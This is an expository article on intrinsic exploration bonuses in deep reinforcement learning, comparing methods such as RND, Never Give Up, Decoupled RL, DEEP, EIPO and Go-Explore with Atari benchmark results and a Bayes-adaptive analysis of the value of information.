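The value function also has to keep adjusting because the bonus for the same state changes as the agent learns, while task reward follows a fixed rule. Burda and colleagues argue that the policy has to find these temporary rewards before they disappear, because each can lead to new states nearby. They trained agents on more copies of Montezuma's Revenge at once while keeping the rate at which the bonus shrank constant. Agents with more copies scored higher after a similar number of policy updates. Agents with memory averaged 10,070 with 1,024 copies, compared with 7,570 with 32 copies and extra training time. The larger runs also processed far more experience in total, so the timing of the bonus may explain only part of the gain.

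Unlike a table of values, a neural network uses the same weights for every state, so a bonus in one room can raise the estimated value of similar-looking rooms, even ones the agent has visited many times. When the bonus fades, the network can also lower the estimated value of a similar room that the agent has never entered.

Rescaling can completely undo the fading of intrinsic rewards as the agent's predictions improve. The program in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards* takes the prediction errors in each batch of experience, subtracts their average, divides by their standard deviation and sets negative results to zero. Errors of 1, 2 and 3 become bonuses of 0, 0 and 1.22. Errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become practically the same bonuses, even though they are a hundred times smaller.

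### Two value estimates, one policy

Burda and colleagues' RND agent might seem to keep the rewards apart, because it has a separate value estimate for each. Its value function is the sum of the two:

V = V_E + V_I

V_E estimates the task return and V_I estimates the intrinsic return. Keeping them separate lets the program discount the task reward by a factor of 0.999 per step and the intrinsic bonus by 0.99. A task reward 500 steps away therefore keeps 61% of its weight, while a bonus at that distance keeps less than 1%.

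The program also ends the task return at "game over" but continues the intrinsic return into the next game. Burda and colleagues give the example of a player attempting a tricky maneuver to reach what may be a secret room. If she fails, she has to replay the beginning, but she can still satisfy her curiosity later. An agent whose intrinsic return dropped to zero at each death might be too cautious to try. The task return has to stop at "game over" because the agent could otherwise collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and do it again.

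Having two estimates was no advantage in itself. When both returns ended at game over, a single estimate of the sum did slightly better.

To update the policy, the program calculates one advantage for the task reward and one for the bonus, then adds them with weights of 2 and 1. Suppose an action has a task advantage of −0.3 and an intrinsic advantage of +0.8. The sum is 2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 = 0.2, so the update makes the action more probable even though it is worse than the policy's average for the task. The program never trains a policy on task reward alone, and even V_E estimates the task return of the policy trained on both rewards.

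Late in training, once the agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. With no further task reward within reach, a small novelty bonus is enough to determine what the agent does.

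Task reward can also discourage exploration. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors, giving up the immediate reward for opening easier ones. The bonus for saving keys was too small to offset that lost reward, and the agent rarely stumbled on the right strategy.

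### Sixty Atari games

By 2019, researchers had reported rising scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but with different learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) put the bonuses into the same agent, Rainbow. They trained this strong descendant of Q-learning for 200 million frames on each of 60 Atari games. They tested RND, ICM and two pseudo-counts with different density models, CTS and PixelCNN, and tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, as was standard. One comparison agent used only ε-greedy exploration. Another used NoisyNets, which adds noise to the network's weights without changing the reward.

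These are some of the final scores:

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 18,773 | 14,856 | 19,092 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
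| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 12,396 | 11,595 | 9,556 |
| Enduro | 2,153 | 2,176 | 2,185 | 2,171 | 32 | 2,264 |

Every bonus helped on Montezuma's Revenge. But in Gravitar and Private Eye, which also have sparse rewards, the ε-greedy agent matched or beat nearly all the others. In games where exploration is easy, the bonuses had little effect on average but sometimes did a lot of harm. RND's score in Chopper Command was about a fifth of the ε-greedy score. In Enduro, a racing game, the ICM agent scored 1,727 after 10 million frames, 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million. Across the whole set of games, only NoisyNets improved clearly on ε-greedy.

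*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, attributes the losses to bonuses "skewing the reward landscape" and notes that NoisyNets optimizes the true reward. This explanation fits the door and room examples, but scores can't establish it. An agent may also score badly because a changing reward makes its value estimates worse, even if the best policy under the combined reward is a good one.

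Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five easier games, in case tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had made the bonuses too strong for other games. This cut CTS's weight to a fifth of its earlier value and left RND's unchanged, but neither did better than ε-greedy overall. Longer training didn't solve the problem either. After a billion frames, only RND had improved on Montezuma's Revenge, and scores on most of the hard games had leveled off.

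A better objection is that the benchmark tested RND's bonus without the separate value estimates and other techniques that Burda and colleagues had used with it. With these additions and a different learning algorithm, PPO, RND had scored 8,666 on Private Eye, against 105 for PPO alone, and 1,859 on Venture, against 0. But while the bonus helped greatly in some games, it hurt greatly in others and made almost no difference on average. Chen and colleagues, who also used PPO, found that across 61 Atari games RND had only a 0.49 probability of beating an agent trained on task reward alone (95% interval 0.46 to 0.52).

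### When the task reward already teaches enough

Atari games differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why a bonus helps in one and hurts in another. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, from August 2026, keeps the game the same and changes only the task reward. In its main test, an invisible path crosses a grid, and stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path changes every episode, so the agent must find the safe squares and remember them. The study trained five kinds of network with memory under three conditions (no bonus, E3B and NovelD), ten times each.

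When the only task reward was for reaching the goal, E3B raised the success rate of one of these networks, RetNet, from 16% to 56%. With an added task reward of 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet succeeded 75% of the time without a bonus and 61% with E3B. Three of the other networks also lost between 8 and 13 percentage points with E3B, and the fifth hardly changed. E3B gives a bonus at every step, so it competes with the task reward at every step. NovelD gives one only on some first visits and did much less harm. It raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 67% to 82%.

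Another version of the task penalized the agent 1/128 for each step off the path. This doesn't change the best policy, which never leaves the path. Without a bonus, however, all the networks learned to stay on squares they had found to be safe, and their success rate was zero. With either bonus, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet succeeded 55% to 59% of the time, even though NovelD's average bonus per step was only 0.3 times the penalty. The bonus only had to get the agent to the goal a few times, after which the agent could learn from the task reward. Comparing the sizes of the bonus and the penalty, as in the example of the door and the room, would have suggested that NovelD was too weak.

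The weight on the bonus also mattered. All these results used a weight of 0.03. At 0.1, the two networks that had gained most from E3B were at 0% after 5 million steps, compared with about 22% at 0.03, though the study ran each of them only once at 0.1. A good weight for one program also doesn't carry over easily to another. Published weights for E3B range from 0.000003 to 1, partly because some programs rescale the bonus before weighting it.

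### Lowering the weight over time

The usual remedy is to start with a high weight on the bonus and lower it on a schedule during training. Once the weight reaches zero, the objective is no longer biased, even if the bonus itself would never have faded. Suppose the weight on the random screen's bonus of 1.2 falls linearly from 1 to 0. A door worth 1 becomes the better choice once the weight drops below 0.83, a sixth of the way through the schedule. A door worth 0.1 doesn't become the better choice until the schedule is 92% complete. If training ends when the schedule does, the policy has little time to learn from a reward that favors that door.

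A schedule also lowers the bonus weight over time regardless of what the agent has found. If the weight reaches zero before the agent has reached any task reward, the agent has no reward to learn from, just as it would have had none without a bonus.

Chen and colleagues found that RND did better on the Atari games with a linear schedule than with a fixed weight. Their version also rescaled the task reward, which helped slightly by itself, so the schedule may not account for all of the improvement. An adaptive method, which adjusts the balance during training, beat the schedule with a probability of 0.59. In most games it shifted toward task reward over time, as a schedule would. In some it shifted toward exploration, and in Carnival the score jumped late in training, just as the method was making that shift. No fixed weight suited every game. Making the two rewards about equal in size helped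 RND a good deal in James Bond but hurt it in Yars' Revenge.

The best decay rate also varies. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) trains simulated robots with an extra reward derived from expert behavior instead of novelty. Decaying this reward slowly worked better for Walker2d and Ant, while fast decay worked better for HalfCheetah, whose expert was very weak. The researchers could choose sensible rates because they knew how good each expert was, but a designer using a novelty bonus seldom knows in advance how long exploration will remain useful.

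In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) used four evolutionary algorithms, each searching for the best way to vary the weights of three extra rewards over time. The agent always received the full task reward as well. The first extra reward was for any action that changed the agent's own state, and the second was a 1/√N novelty bonus. The third was for being close to the goal, which is not intrinsic because it refers to the task. The algorithms tested each candidate schedule by training a new agent from scratch.

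In a puzzle with a key and a locked door, agents trained on task reward alone averaged 0.668, and the four evolved schedules averaged between 0.672 and 0.744. These gains are small compared with the variation between runs, and the study reports no significance tests. In a second puzzle, task reward alone averaged 0.871. One evolved schedule reached 0.902, but another scored 0.755 and the remaining two scored only 0.266, with seven of ten runs at zero. The search had evaluated every schedule on a single random seed, and these two failed on most other seeds.

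Schedules designed by hand did worse. Equal, constant weights scored zero in both puzzles, as did a sequence modeled on child development, which moved from the reward for having an effect to novelty and then to closeness. The reverse order scored zero in the first puzzle and 0.628 in the second. The low scores may be because two of the extra rewards never fade and stop only when the episode ends, so an agent standing next to the goal can earn more by not finishing. All of the evolved schedules began with novelty as the largest of the three weights, and in the first puzzle three of the four also ended that way, so they don't support the idea that novelty should always give way to the other rewards.

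*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards* replaces the schedule with a weight that depends on the state. Two states can earn the same bonus even if exploring from only one of them tends to lead to task reward. A small network therefore learns to give the bonus more weight in states where a high weighted bonus tends to come before a high task return. On a set of sparse-reward puzzles, the paper reports faster and more stable learning than with a fixed weight. But until the agent finds its first task reward, all task returns are zero, so the network has no basis for giving the bonus more weight in one state than in another. The weight also has a positive minimum, so the single policy keeps learning from the bonus until training ends.

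## Training a separate policy on task reward alone

With a schedule or an adaptive weight, one policy still has to both explore and perform the task. But a designer usually wants exploration only for the experience it produces, so the policy that explores doesn't have to be the one the designer keeps. A program can explore with one policy and use the recorded experience to train another, the task policy, on task reward alone.

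In the example of the door and the room, the exploration policy could choose the room forever. The task policy would learn from the same visits that the room gives no task reward. It would choose the door, as long as the exploration policy had tried the door at some point.

### How Decoupled RL works

Schäfer and colleagues call their version of this design Decoupled RL (DeRL). Training repeats four steps:

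1. The exploration policy acts in the environment, and the program records each state, action, task reward and next state.
2. The program computes an intrinsic reward for each recorded step.
3. It updates the exploration policy on the combined reward.
4. It updates the task policy on the same steps, using the task reward alone.

The task policy has its own value function, which estimates only task return. Researchers run this policy to measure its score, and after training they can delete the exploration policy and the code that computes the bonus.

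The fourth step needs a correction. Methods that adjust a policy network directly assume that the policy under training chose the action, but here the exploration policy chose it. The program therefore multiplies each update by an importance weight:

ρ = π_task(a | s) / π_explore(a | s)

The numerator is the probability that the task policy would take action a in state s, and the denominator is the probability that the exploration policy would take it. Suppose that in some state the exploration policy moves right 80% of the time and the task policy would move right 20% of the time. Over 100 visits, the program records about 80 moves right and 20 moves left. Each move right gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each move left gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted counts are about 20 moves right and 80 left, the mix that the task policy would have produced.

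Importance weights work badly when the two policies differ a lot. If the exploration policy takes an action once in a thousand visits and the task policy would take it half the time, that one experience gets a weight of 500 and can dominate the update. If the exploration policy never takes the action, there is no experience to weight. The weight also corrects only for the action taken at that step, not for how the agent reached the state. Correcting for the route means multiplying the weights along it, and ten weights of 4 multiply to more than a million. Using only the current step's weight avoids such large products, but the task policy then learns mostly about states that the exploration policy visits often.

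Q-learning doesn't need such weights, but it can be unreliable when the recorded data doesn't cover the actions the task policy would choose.

### DeepSea and Hallway

In DeepSea, a grid where the agent must move right at every step to reach the goal, a single policy trained on the combined reward is sensitive to the weight on the bonus. Schäfer and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100. At a weight of 100, an intrinsic reward of 1 is worth a hundred times the reward for reaching the goal. With a bonus of 1/√N, the agent must visit a cell 10,000 times before the weighted bonus there falls to the value of the goal. Until then, the combined reward gives the policy little incentive to reach the goal.

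DeRL was more robust to the size of the bonus and how fast it decayed. This is expected, because too large a bonus can distort the exploration policy's behavior but not the reward used to train the task policy. In the best cases, the decoupled agents reached the same task return as single-policy agents in 40% fewer episodes.

The study's most informative run trained the exploration policy on the bonus alone. That policy never scored well in DeepSea, because the bonus no longer rewarded returning to the goal once the goal had become familiar. The task policy still solved the task, so it can't have been imitating the exploration policy's usual behavior. Only one path in DeepSea leads to the goal, so the exploration policy must have followed it at least occasionally, and those few episodes were enough for a policy that learned from task reward.

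This run is the clearest evidence for the usual account of intrinsic reward. The bonus alone determined how the agent gathered experience, but the policy the designer would keep still pursued the goal.

Results were worse in Hallway, the study's other sparse-reward environment, where some decoupled agents learned unstably or failed to solve the task. Schäfer and colleagues attribute the instability to divergence between the two policies. They found that penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policies could reduce this instability.

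### An explorer that ignores the task

*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021) introduces DEEP, a method that by default trains the exploration policy only on the bonus. DEEP addresses the problem of outdated bonuses, which has little to do with bias. Off-policy programs keep old experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. If the program stores the original bonus with each experience, the buffer fills with outdated rewards. For example, if the bonus for a state is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, then after a hundred visits the average stored bonus is almost twice the current one. The exploration policy therefore keeps returning to places that are no longer novel.

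DEEP recalculates the bonus each time it uses a stored step. It also updates the exploration policy much more aggressively than usual, with a higher learning rate and more updates per step. Such aggressive updates would be too risky for a policy that also had to perform the task, but the exploration policy doesn't need to converge.

In DERL the exploration policy alone decides what to do during training. In DEEP both policies have a say:

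π_behavior(a | s) ∝ π_task(a | s) · π_explore(a | s)

If the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the exploration policy gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the products are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29. The agent most often takes the second action, which has a moderate probability under both policies. In practice, the program draws a few candidate actions from the task policy and uses the exploration policy to choose among them, so the agent rarely takes an action that has a very low probability under the task policy.

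Whitney and colleagues first tested DEEP on a 40 × 40 grid with one goal, after giving each agent 20 episodes of experience from a skilled policy. Q-learning alone quickly found the best route and then visited almost nothing else. An agent trained on the combined reward kept exploring and was slow to settle on the route. DEEP's task policy learned the route as fast as Q-learning alone, and the DEEP agent covered far more of the grid during training than the combined-reward agent.

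The next experiments used four simulated control tasks, each in two versions. The original versions have helpful starting positions or rewards that guide the agent toward success, and the modified versions don't. The base algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method. On the original tasks, adding the bonus to SAC's single policy hurt performance badly in two cases and made no difference in the other two, while DEEP did about as well as SAC or slightly better. On the modified tasks, DEEP learned fastest overall, while adding the bonus to SAC's single policy helped on two tasks and hurt on two.

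Whitney and colleagues also trained an agent that estimated the two returns separately but had a single policy that maximized their sum. It never did better than the ordinary combined-reward agent, so the gain comes from having two policies. Separate value estimates alone did not help Burda and colleagues' RND agent either.

Random movement sometimes finds a goal sooner than DEEP. It did so when the goal was very small and close to the start of a long narrow room, because DEEP quickly moved on to cover the rest of the room. On the control tasks, DEEP's task policy is still trained with an intrinsic reward, the entropy bonus in SAC. DEEP depends on the randomness that this bonus preserves, because the exploration policy can choose only among actions that the task policy proposes.

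### A policy with the bonus weight at zero

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) uses an intrinsic reward that is meant to last. The reward is an episodic bonus of roughly 1/√n, where n counts visits to similar states, multiplied by an RND-based measure of lifetime novelty clipped to between 1 and 5. Because the multiplier never falls below 1, the episodic bonus remains even after a state has lost all its lifetime novelty.

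A policy trained on such a reward would always be partly driven by it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues write that the exploratory behavior would be part of the value function and "cannot be easily turned off". Instead of a single policy, they therefore train a family of them in one network, which takes the bonus weight as an input:

r_i = r_ext + β_i·r_int, with β_0 = 0

The network estimates a separate value Q(s, a, β_i) for each weight β_i on the exploration bonus. To turn off exploration, the program sets the weight to zero and takes the action with the highest value. Two policies, one with the bonus and one without, would be enough for this, but they might behave very differently. The researchers say that adding intermediate weights makes training more efficient.

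The agent doubled the base agent's performance on the hard-exploration games in a set of 57 Atari games. It averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, where no earlier algorithm had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-made features.

Setting the weight β to zero removes the bonus from the task policy's objective, but the bonus can still affect that policy. All the policies share one network, so training on the bonus changes weights that the task policy uses. The network also receives the agent's last intrinsic reward as an input, whatever the value of β. Deleting the novelty calculation after training, as DeRL allows, would therefore change the network's input. Even at β = 0, the policy could in principle act differently in a novel place, although it would have learned to do so only because this helped with the task.

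Agent57, a successor from 2020, separated the rewards further. Bagot, Mets and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning of Intrinsically Motivated Options in the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe two changes. Agent57 estimates the task return and the intrinsic return with separate value functions, which made training more stable. It also chooses the bonus weight during training with a bandit, a simple learning rule that tries several options and comes to favor those that have worked well. Agent57 was the first program to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games. According to Bagot and colleagues, however, the separation means that the task policy no longer benefits from features of the environment that the network learns while exploring.

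### Exploring on request

Bagot and colleagues' method, Deep Explore Options, gives the task policy some control over exploration. They train one explorer for each kind of intrinsic reward and give the task policy an extra action for each explorer. When the task policy takes one of these actions, the corresponding explorer controls the agent for a fixed number of steps, 50 in the main experiments. The task reward the agent collects during those steps counts as the reward for that action, so the task policy can learn when to explore from task reward alone.

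In a small grid with four rooms, the task policy early in training called on the explorer mostly in places far from the goal, where it had not yet learned what to do. On eleven Atari games, the method was broadly competitive with the earlier benchmark agents. It fell short of the single-policy RND agent on Montezuma's Revenge. Bagot and colleagues found their explorers weaker there than the agent in the original RND study, though the explorers did learn to reach the first key without task reward.

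One experiment tested how much harm a bad intrinsic reward could do by adding an explorer whose rewards were pure random noise. This explorer had no visible effect on the scores. A single policy trained on the sum of the task reward and all three intrinsic rewards did poorly without careful tuning.

Pitfall! shows the same protection with ordinary exploration bonuses. Touching most objects in this game loses the agent points. The explorers sought them out anyway, while the task policy learned to do nothing and keep its score at zero. This is good evidence that the task policy did not learn to pursue the bonuses, but the agent still did poorly, because it never learned to collect the game's large rewards.

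During training, the program also forces the agent to explore some of the time. In every game except Solaris, the task policy scored higher without this forced exploration. The designer can delete the explorers, leaving an ordinary task policy, or keep them, leaving an agent that can still call on a curiosity-driven subroutine but decides when to do so based on expected task reward.

### Explorers that cannot be kept

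In some designs, the exploration policy can't be used after training because it needs information that is available only during training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, train teams of agents for simulated football and for battles in the game StarCraft. Each agent sees only part of the field when it plays, but during training its exploration policy has access to the full state. This policy earns intrinsic reward when the agent's action changes the predicted next state, given what its teammates do. During training, the agent takes the exploration policy's action with a fixed probability and otherwise takes the action that its task policy rates highest.

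After training, Li and colleagues remove the exploration policies, which they compare to scaffolding. They report faster learning and higher win rates than with other exploration methods. The task policies have less information than the exploration policies had, so they could not simply copy them.

Go-Explore (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, *First Return, Then Explore*, 2021) discards its explorer after the first of two phases. In the first phase, the program keeps an archive of places the agent has reached, grouping similar screens together. It picks a place from the archive, favoring those it has seldom visited, and returns the agent there, for example by restoring a saved game state. The agent then explores from that point, often with random actions, and the program archives any new places and any better routes to old ones. In the second phase, a learning algorithm trains a policy from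 the best recorded routes. It can start the agent near the end of a route and move the starting point back as the agent improves.

Go-Explore uses visit counts to choose where exploration begins. The version that restores saved states does not use these counts as a reward and has no exploration policy to train, so novelty guides the search, but no network learns to seek it. In the second phase, the policy also learns from its own attempts at the task, using the task reward.

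### Learning from someone else's experience

A task policy that learns from data collected by another policy faces distribution shift, meaning that the states and actions in its training data differ from those it will encounter when it acts. Suppose a state has three actions. The exploration policy has tried two of them, and the task policy's network has correctly learned that they are worth 1 and 2. The data contain no examples of the third action in that state, so the network's estimate of 5 for it is a guess based on similar states.

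The Q-learning target uses the highest estimate, so this 5 raises the value of every state that leads here, and the task policy learns to head for the untried action. If the task policy collected its own data, it would soon try the action, receive no reward and lower the estimate. In DeRL, the estimate stays too high until the exploration policy happens to try the action. A table of values would eventually have no such errors if the data covered every state and action, but a neural network always has to extrapolate to some of the situations it will meet.

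The best-known demonstration of this problem uses no intrinsic reward. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents "in tandem" on Atari games. Both agents used the same algorithm and network architecture but started with different random weights. Only the active agent chose actions. The passive agent trained on the same experience, in the same order, to maximize the same reward.

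In many games the passive agent did far worse than the active one, though one might expect them to end up about equally good. The researchers took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which one kitten walked around while a second, in a basket attached to it, was carried through the same movements. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements normally by sight.

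Ostrovski and colleagues looked for the cause by varying the setup. In one test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and let the copy keep learning from the original's games. The copy started with a good policy but got worse. Q-learning trains estimates on other estimates, which amplified the errors but was not their only source. The main problem was that the network had to generalize from data that did not cover its own mistakes well. Letting the passive agent gather even a modest share of the experience itself closed much of the gap.

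These results don't carry over directly to DeRL, where the shift could be worse or milder. DeRL's exploration policy has a different reward, so it may differ from the task policy more than two tandem agents differ from each other, which should make the shift worse. But it also explores more widely than an agent trained for a high score, so its data may cover more of the task policy's possible errors. Results on DeepSea and Hallway suggest that either effect can be larger.

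The natural remedy is to let the task policy gather some of the data. *MULEX*, an earlier design from 2019, trains one policy for the task and others for exploration. The policies take turns acting, and all of them learn off-policy from one shared buffer. DEEP gets a similar benefit from its product rule, since the task policy proposes the actions. Go-Explore's second phase serves the same purpose.

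A program can also limit what the task policy learns from the collected data. *β-DQN* (2025) keeps an estimate, β, of how often the agent has taken each action in each state. It also learns two value functions for the task, one by ordinary Q-learning and the other only from actions that the data cover, which keeps guesses about untried actions from spreading to other estimates. If the ordinary estimate is high for an action that the data hardly cover, the agent can test that action. The method builds a set of policies from these functions, including one that only exploits what the agent knows, and switches among them while gathering data. It needs no novelty bonus, and it performed best on most of the easy and hard exploration tasks in the study.

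*β-DQN* also shows that exploration for its own sake can fail, since a policy that always took the action with the lowest estimated frequency learned nothing. That rule is much cruder than DeRL's bonus-only explorer, which succeeded in DeepSea because its value function let it plan a path to a novel cell several steps away.

### Making the explorer good at the task

The KL penalty that helped DeRL in Hallway keeps the two policies similar, so that the record contains more of what the task policy would do. Chen and colleagues propose a constraint on results instead of behavior. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), looks for the exploration policy with the highest combined return among those that earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy:

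maximize J_E+I(π_explore) subject to J_E(π_explore) = max J_E(π_task)

J_E is the expected task return, and J_E+I is the expected return from the task reward and the exploration bonus combined. When many policies are equally good at the task, the method favors the one with the highest expected bonus. The constraint rules out exploration that reduces task return.

Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so the algorithm compares the exploration policy with its current task policy. It trains the exploration policy on the reward (1 + α)·r_ext + r_int and adjusts α during training. If the exploration policy earns less task reward than the task policy, α rises to give task reward more weight, and if it earns more, α falls.

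In Chen and colleagues' small navigation game, moving dots in a corridor kept producing a bonus. During training, α fell for about the first half million steps, leveled off once the agent had found the task reward, and rose after about a million steps. The agent collected more task reward than one trained on the combined reward, and slightly more than one trained on task reward alone, which sometimes failed to find the goal.

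The two policies also take turns gathering data. While one acts, the program mainly improves the other, and it switches them when the current stage stops making progress. In the stages when the task policy acts, it also trains on its own experience and task reward, so it doesn't learn only from data the exploration policy gathered.

Its separation from the bonus is less strict than in DeRL. While the exploration policy gathers the data, the task policy's update uses the exploration policy's value function, which includes future intrinsic return. These values would cancel over an episode if the calculation were exact, but the program approximates it using the states that the exploration policy visits, so the task policy may acquire some preference for novel states. The two policies also share most of their network.

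### Sixty-one Atari games

Chen and colleagues compared methods by the probability that a run of one beats a run of the other on the same game, averaged over 61 Atari games with at least five runs each. EIPO had a 0.65 probability (95% interval 0.62 to 0.67) of beating a policy trained on task reward alone, compared with 0.49 for a single policy using the same RND bonus. EIPO also won more often than it lost against every other method they tried.

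One of those methods was an adapted DeRL. It trained a task policy on task reward alone, and an exploration policy on the combined reward minus a KL penalty for differing from the task policy. On the games that Chen and colleagues used to represent hard exploration, it averaged 1.54, where a score of 1 equals the performance of task-only training. Ordinary RND averaged 385 and EIPO averaged 436.

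Nearly all of the separate policies' shortfall in average score comes from one game, Montezuma's Revenge, where task-only training averaged 0.2 points and RND averaged 2,280. Scores are divided by the task-only result, so RND's score on this game becomes about 11,400, which adds about 380 to its average over 30 games. The median scores were 1.22 for RND, 1.13 for EIPO and 1.00 for the decoupled version. The 30 games are also only those where RND did better than task-only training, and they include Breakout and Boxing, where an agent hardly needs curiosity.

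Raw scores from individual games give a better picture:

| Game | Task reward only | RND, one policy | Decoupled RND | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.2 | 2,280 | 0 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,439 | 1,146 |
| Phoenix | 8,265 | 10,538 | 17,961 | 16,344 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 9,965 | 4,929 |
| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 42,557 | 48,303 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 14,996 | 15,352 |

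In Elevator Action and James Bond, where the bonus badly hurt a single policy, the decoupled version recovered most or all of the loss, as intended. It also did well in Venture, which has sparse rewards. Its failure on Montezuma's Revenge is still serious because exploration matters most in that game.

The KL penalty is a likely reason. Until the agent finds a task reward, the task policy has learned nothing useful, but the penalty still pulls the exploration policy toward it. EIPO's constraint doesn't have this effect at that stage, because if the best known task policy scores zero, every exploration policy that scores zero satisfies the constraint, and the bonus can direct the agent. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent distribution shift can therefore also prevent the exploration that was the reason for training a second policy. The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, since EIPO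 differs from the decoupled version in other ways, including which policy gathers the data.

EIPO also has trouble when the bonus is bad enough. Chen and colleagues tried it with ICM, the curiosity bonus based on prediction error, without retuning. In Kaboom!, the screen flashes bright colors when the agent dies, so ICM gives a large reward for dying. EIPO reduced the harm there, but it still did poorly in Enduro, where ICM had also ruined Ali Taïga and colleagues' single-policy agent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to EIPO's inability to turn the bonus off completely. In EIPO's formula, raising α makes the task reward larger, but the intrinsic reward keeps a weight of 1.

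## The value of information, and bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who doesn't want to train a second policy can leave the bonus in a single policy's reward signal, provided the bonus has a form that can't change which policy is best. Understanding what a bonus stands in for, and why an agent whose only objective is task reward would need one, helps identify those forms.

### A learner that explores for task reward alone

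Exploration is useful when the agent finds something that lets it collect more task reward later. Most learning algorithms don't account for this gain. They favor the actions with the highest estimated value, as if those estimates were final, and explore only because of added randomness or a bonus. An ideal learner would count the later gain as part of its return and explore exactly when that gain outweighed the reward lost by exploring.

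In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell describe this learner with a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, an idea that goes back to the 1950s. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each environment it might face. The state of the process has two parts:

⟨s, h⟩

Here s is the ordinary state, and h is the history of all states, actions and rewards so far. Bayes' rule combines the prior with h to give the probabilities the agent should now believe. The reward for an action is the expected task reward under those probabilities, and each step is added to h.

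A policy for this process chooses an action for each combination of situation and past experience, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The best such policy, called Bayes-optimal, has the highest expected task return over its whole lifetime, including the time it spends learning, and its reward has no intrinsic component.

The paper's example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush is usually bare, but with probability 0.1 it gives 150 per step. Moving from one plant to the other gives a reward of −5, and the caterpillar has to take a bite at the bush to find out what is there. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Moving to the bush and staying there, whatever it holds, is worth 280, so a caterpillar that compares only these two fixed plans never leaves the weed.

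It does better if it plans to use what it learns. It can take one bite at the bush, stay if there is food, and otherwise go back:

−5 + 0.95 × [0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × (−0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420)] ≈ 600

The 3,000 is the value of eating at a good bush forever. Since 600 is more than 420, the ideal learner explores for the food.

Exploring is not always worth it. A lower discount factor makes the distant benefit count for less:

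| Plan | Return with γ = 0.95 | Return with γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the weed | 420 | 105 |
| Move to the bush for good | 280 | 55 |
| Try the bush, then choose | 600 | 100.5 |

The ideal caterpillar stays where it hatched if the discount factor is below about 0.815. Even at 0.95, it stays if the chance of food at the bush is less than about 2.8%. It may then spend its life on the weed when the bush next to it is full of food. So an ideal learner doesn't always end up with the best policy for its actual environment.

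A bonus can make up for an algorithm that considers only fixed plans. Suppose the caterpillar gets a one-time bonus of 150 for its first bite at the bush. With γ = 0.95, moving to the bush now looks worth 280 + 0.95 × 150 = 422.5, slightly more than the weed, so the caterpillar goes, takes a bite and revises its plan. But with γ = 0.8, the same bonus raises the apparent value of the move from 55 to 175, and the caterpillar makes a trip that an ideal learner would skip. Similarly, the bonus for the agent with the door and the room led it to enter the room four times when one look would have been enough.

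An agent that could plan like the ideal learner would not need a separate curiosity reward. But the plan has to cover every history the agent might go through, and the number of histories grows exponentially with time. The calculation is intractable except in small problems, so designers use bonuses instead.

### Information and opportunity

*BAMDP Shaping* splits the value of an ideal learner's position into two parts:

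V\*(s, h) = [V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)] + V\*(s, h₀)

The history h₀ is the agent's initial history, before it has learned anything. The last term is the value of opportunity, the value of being in state s with only the initial beliefs. The term in brackets is the value of information, the extra task return the agent can expect from s because of what it has learned.

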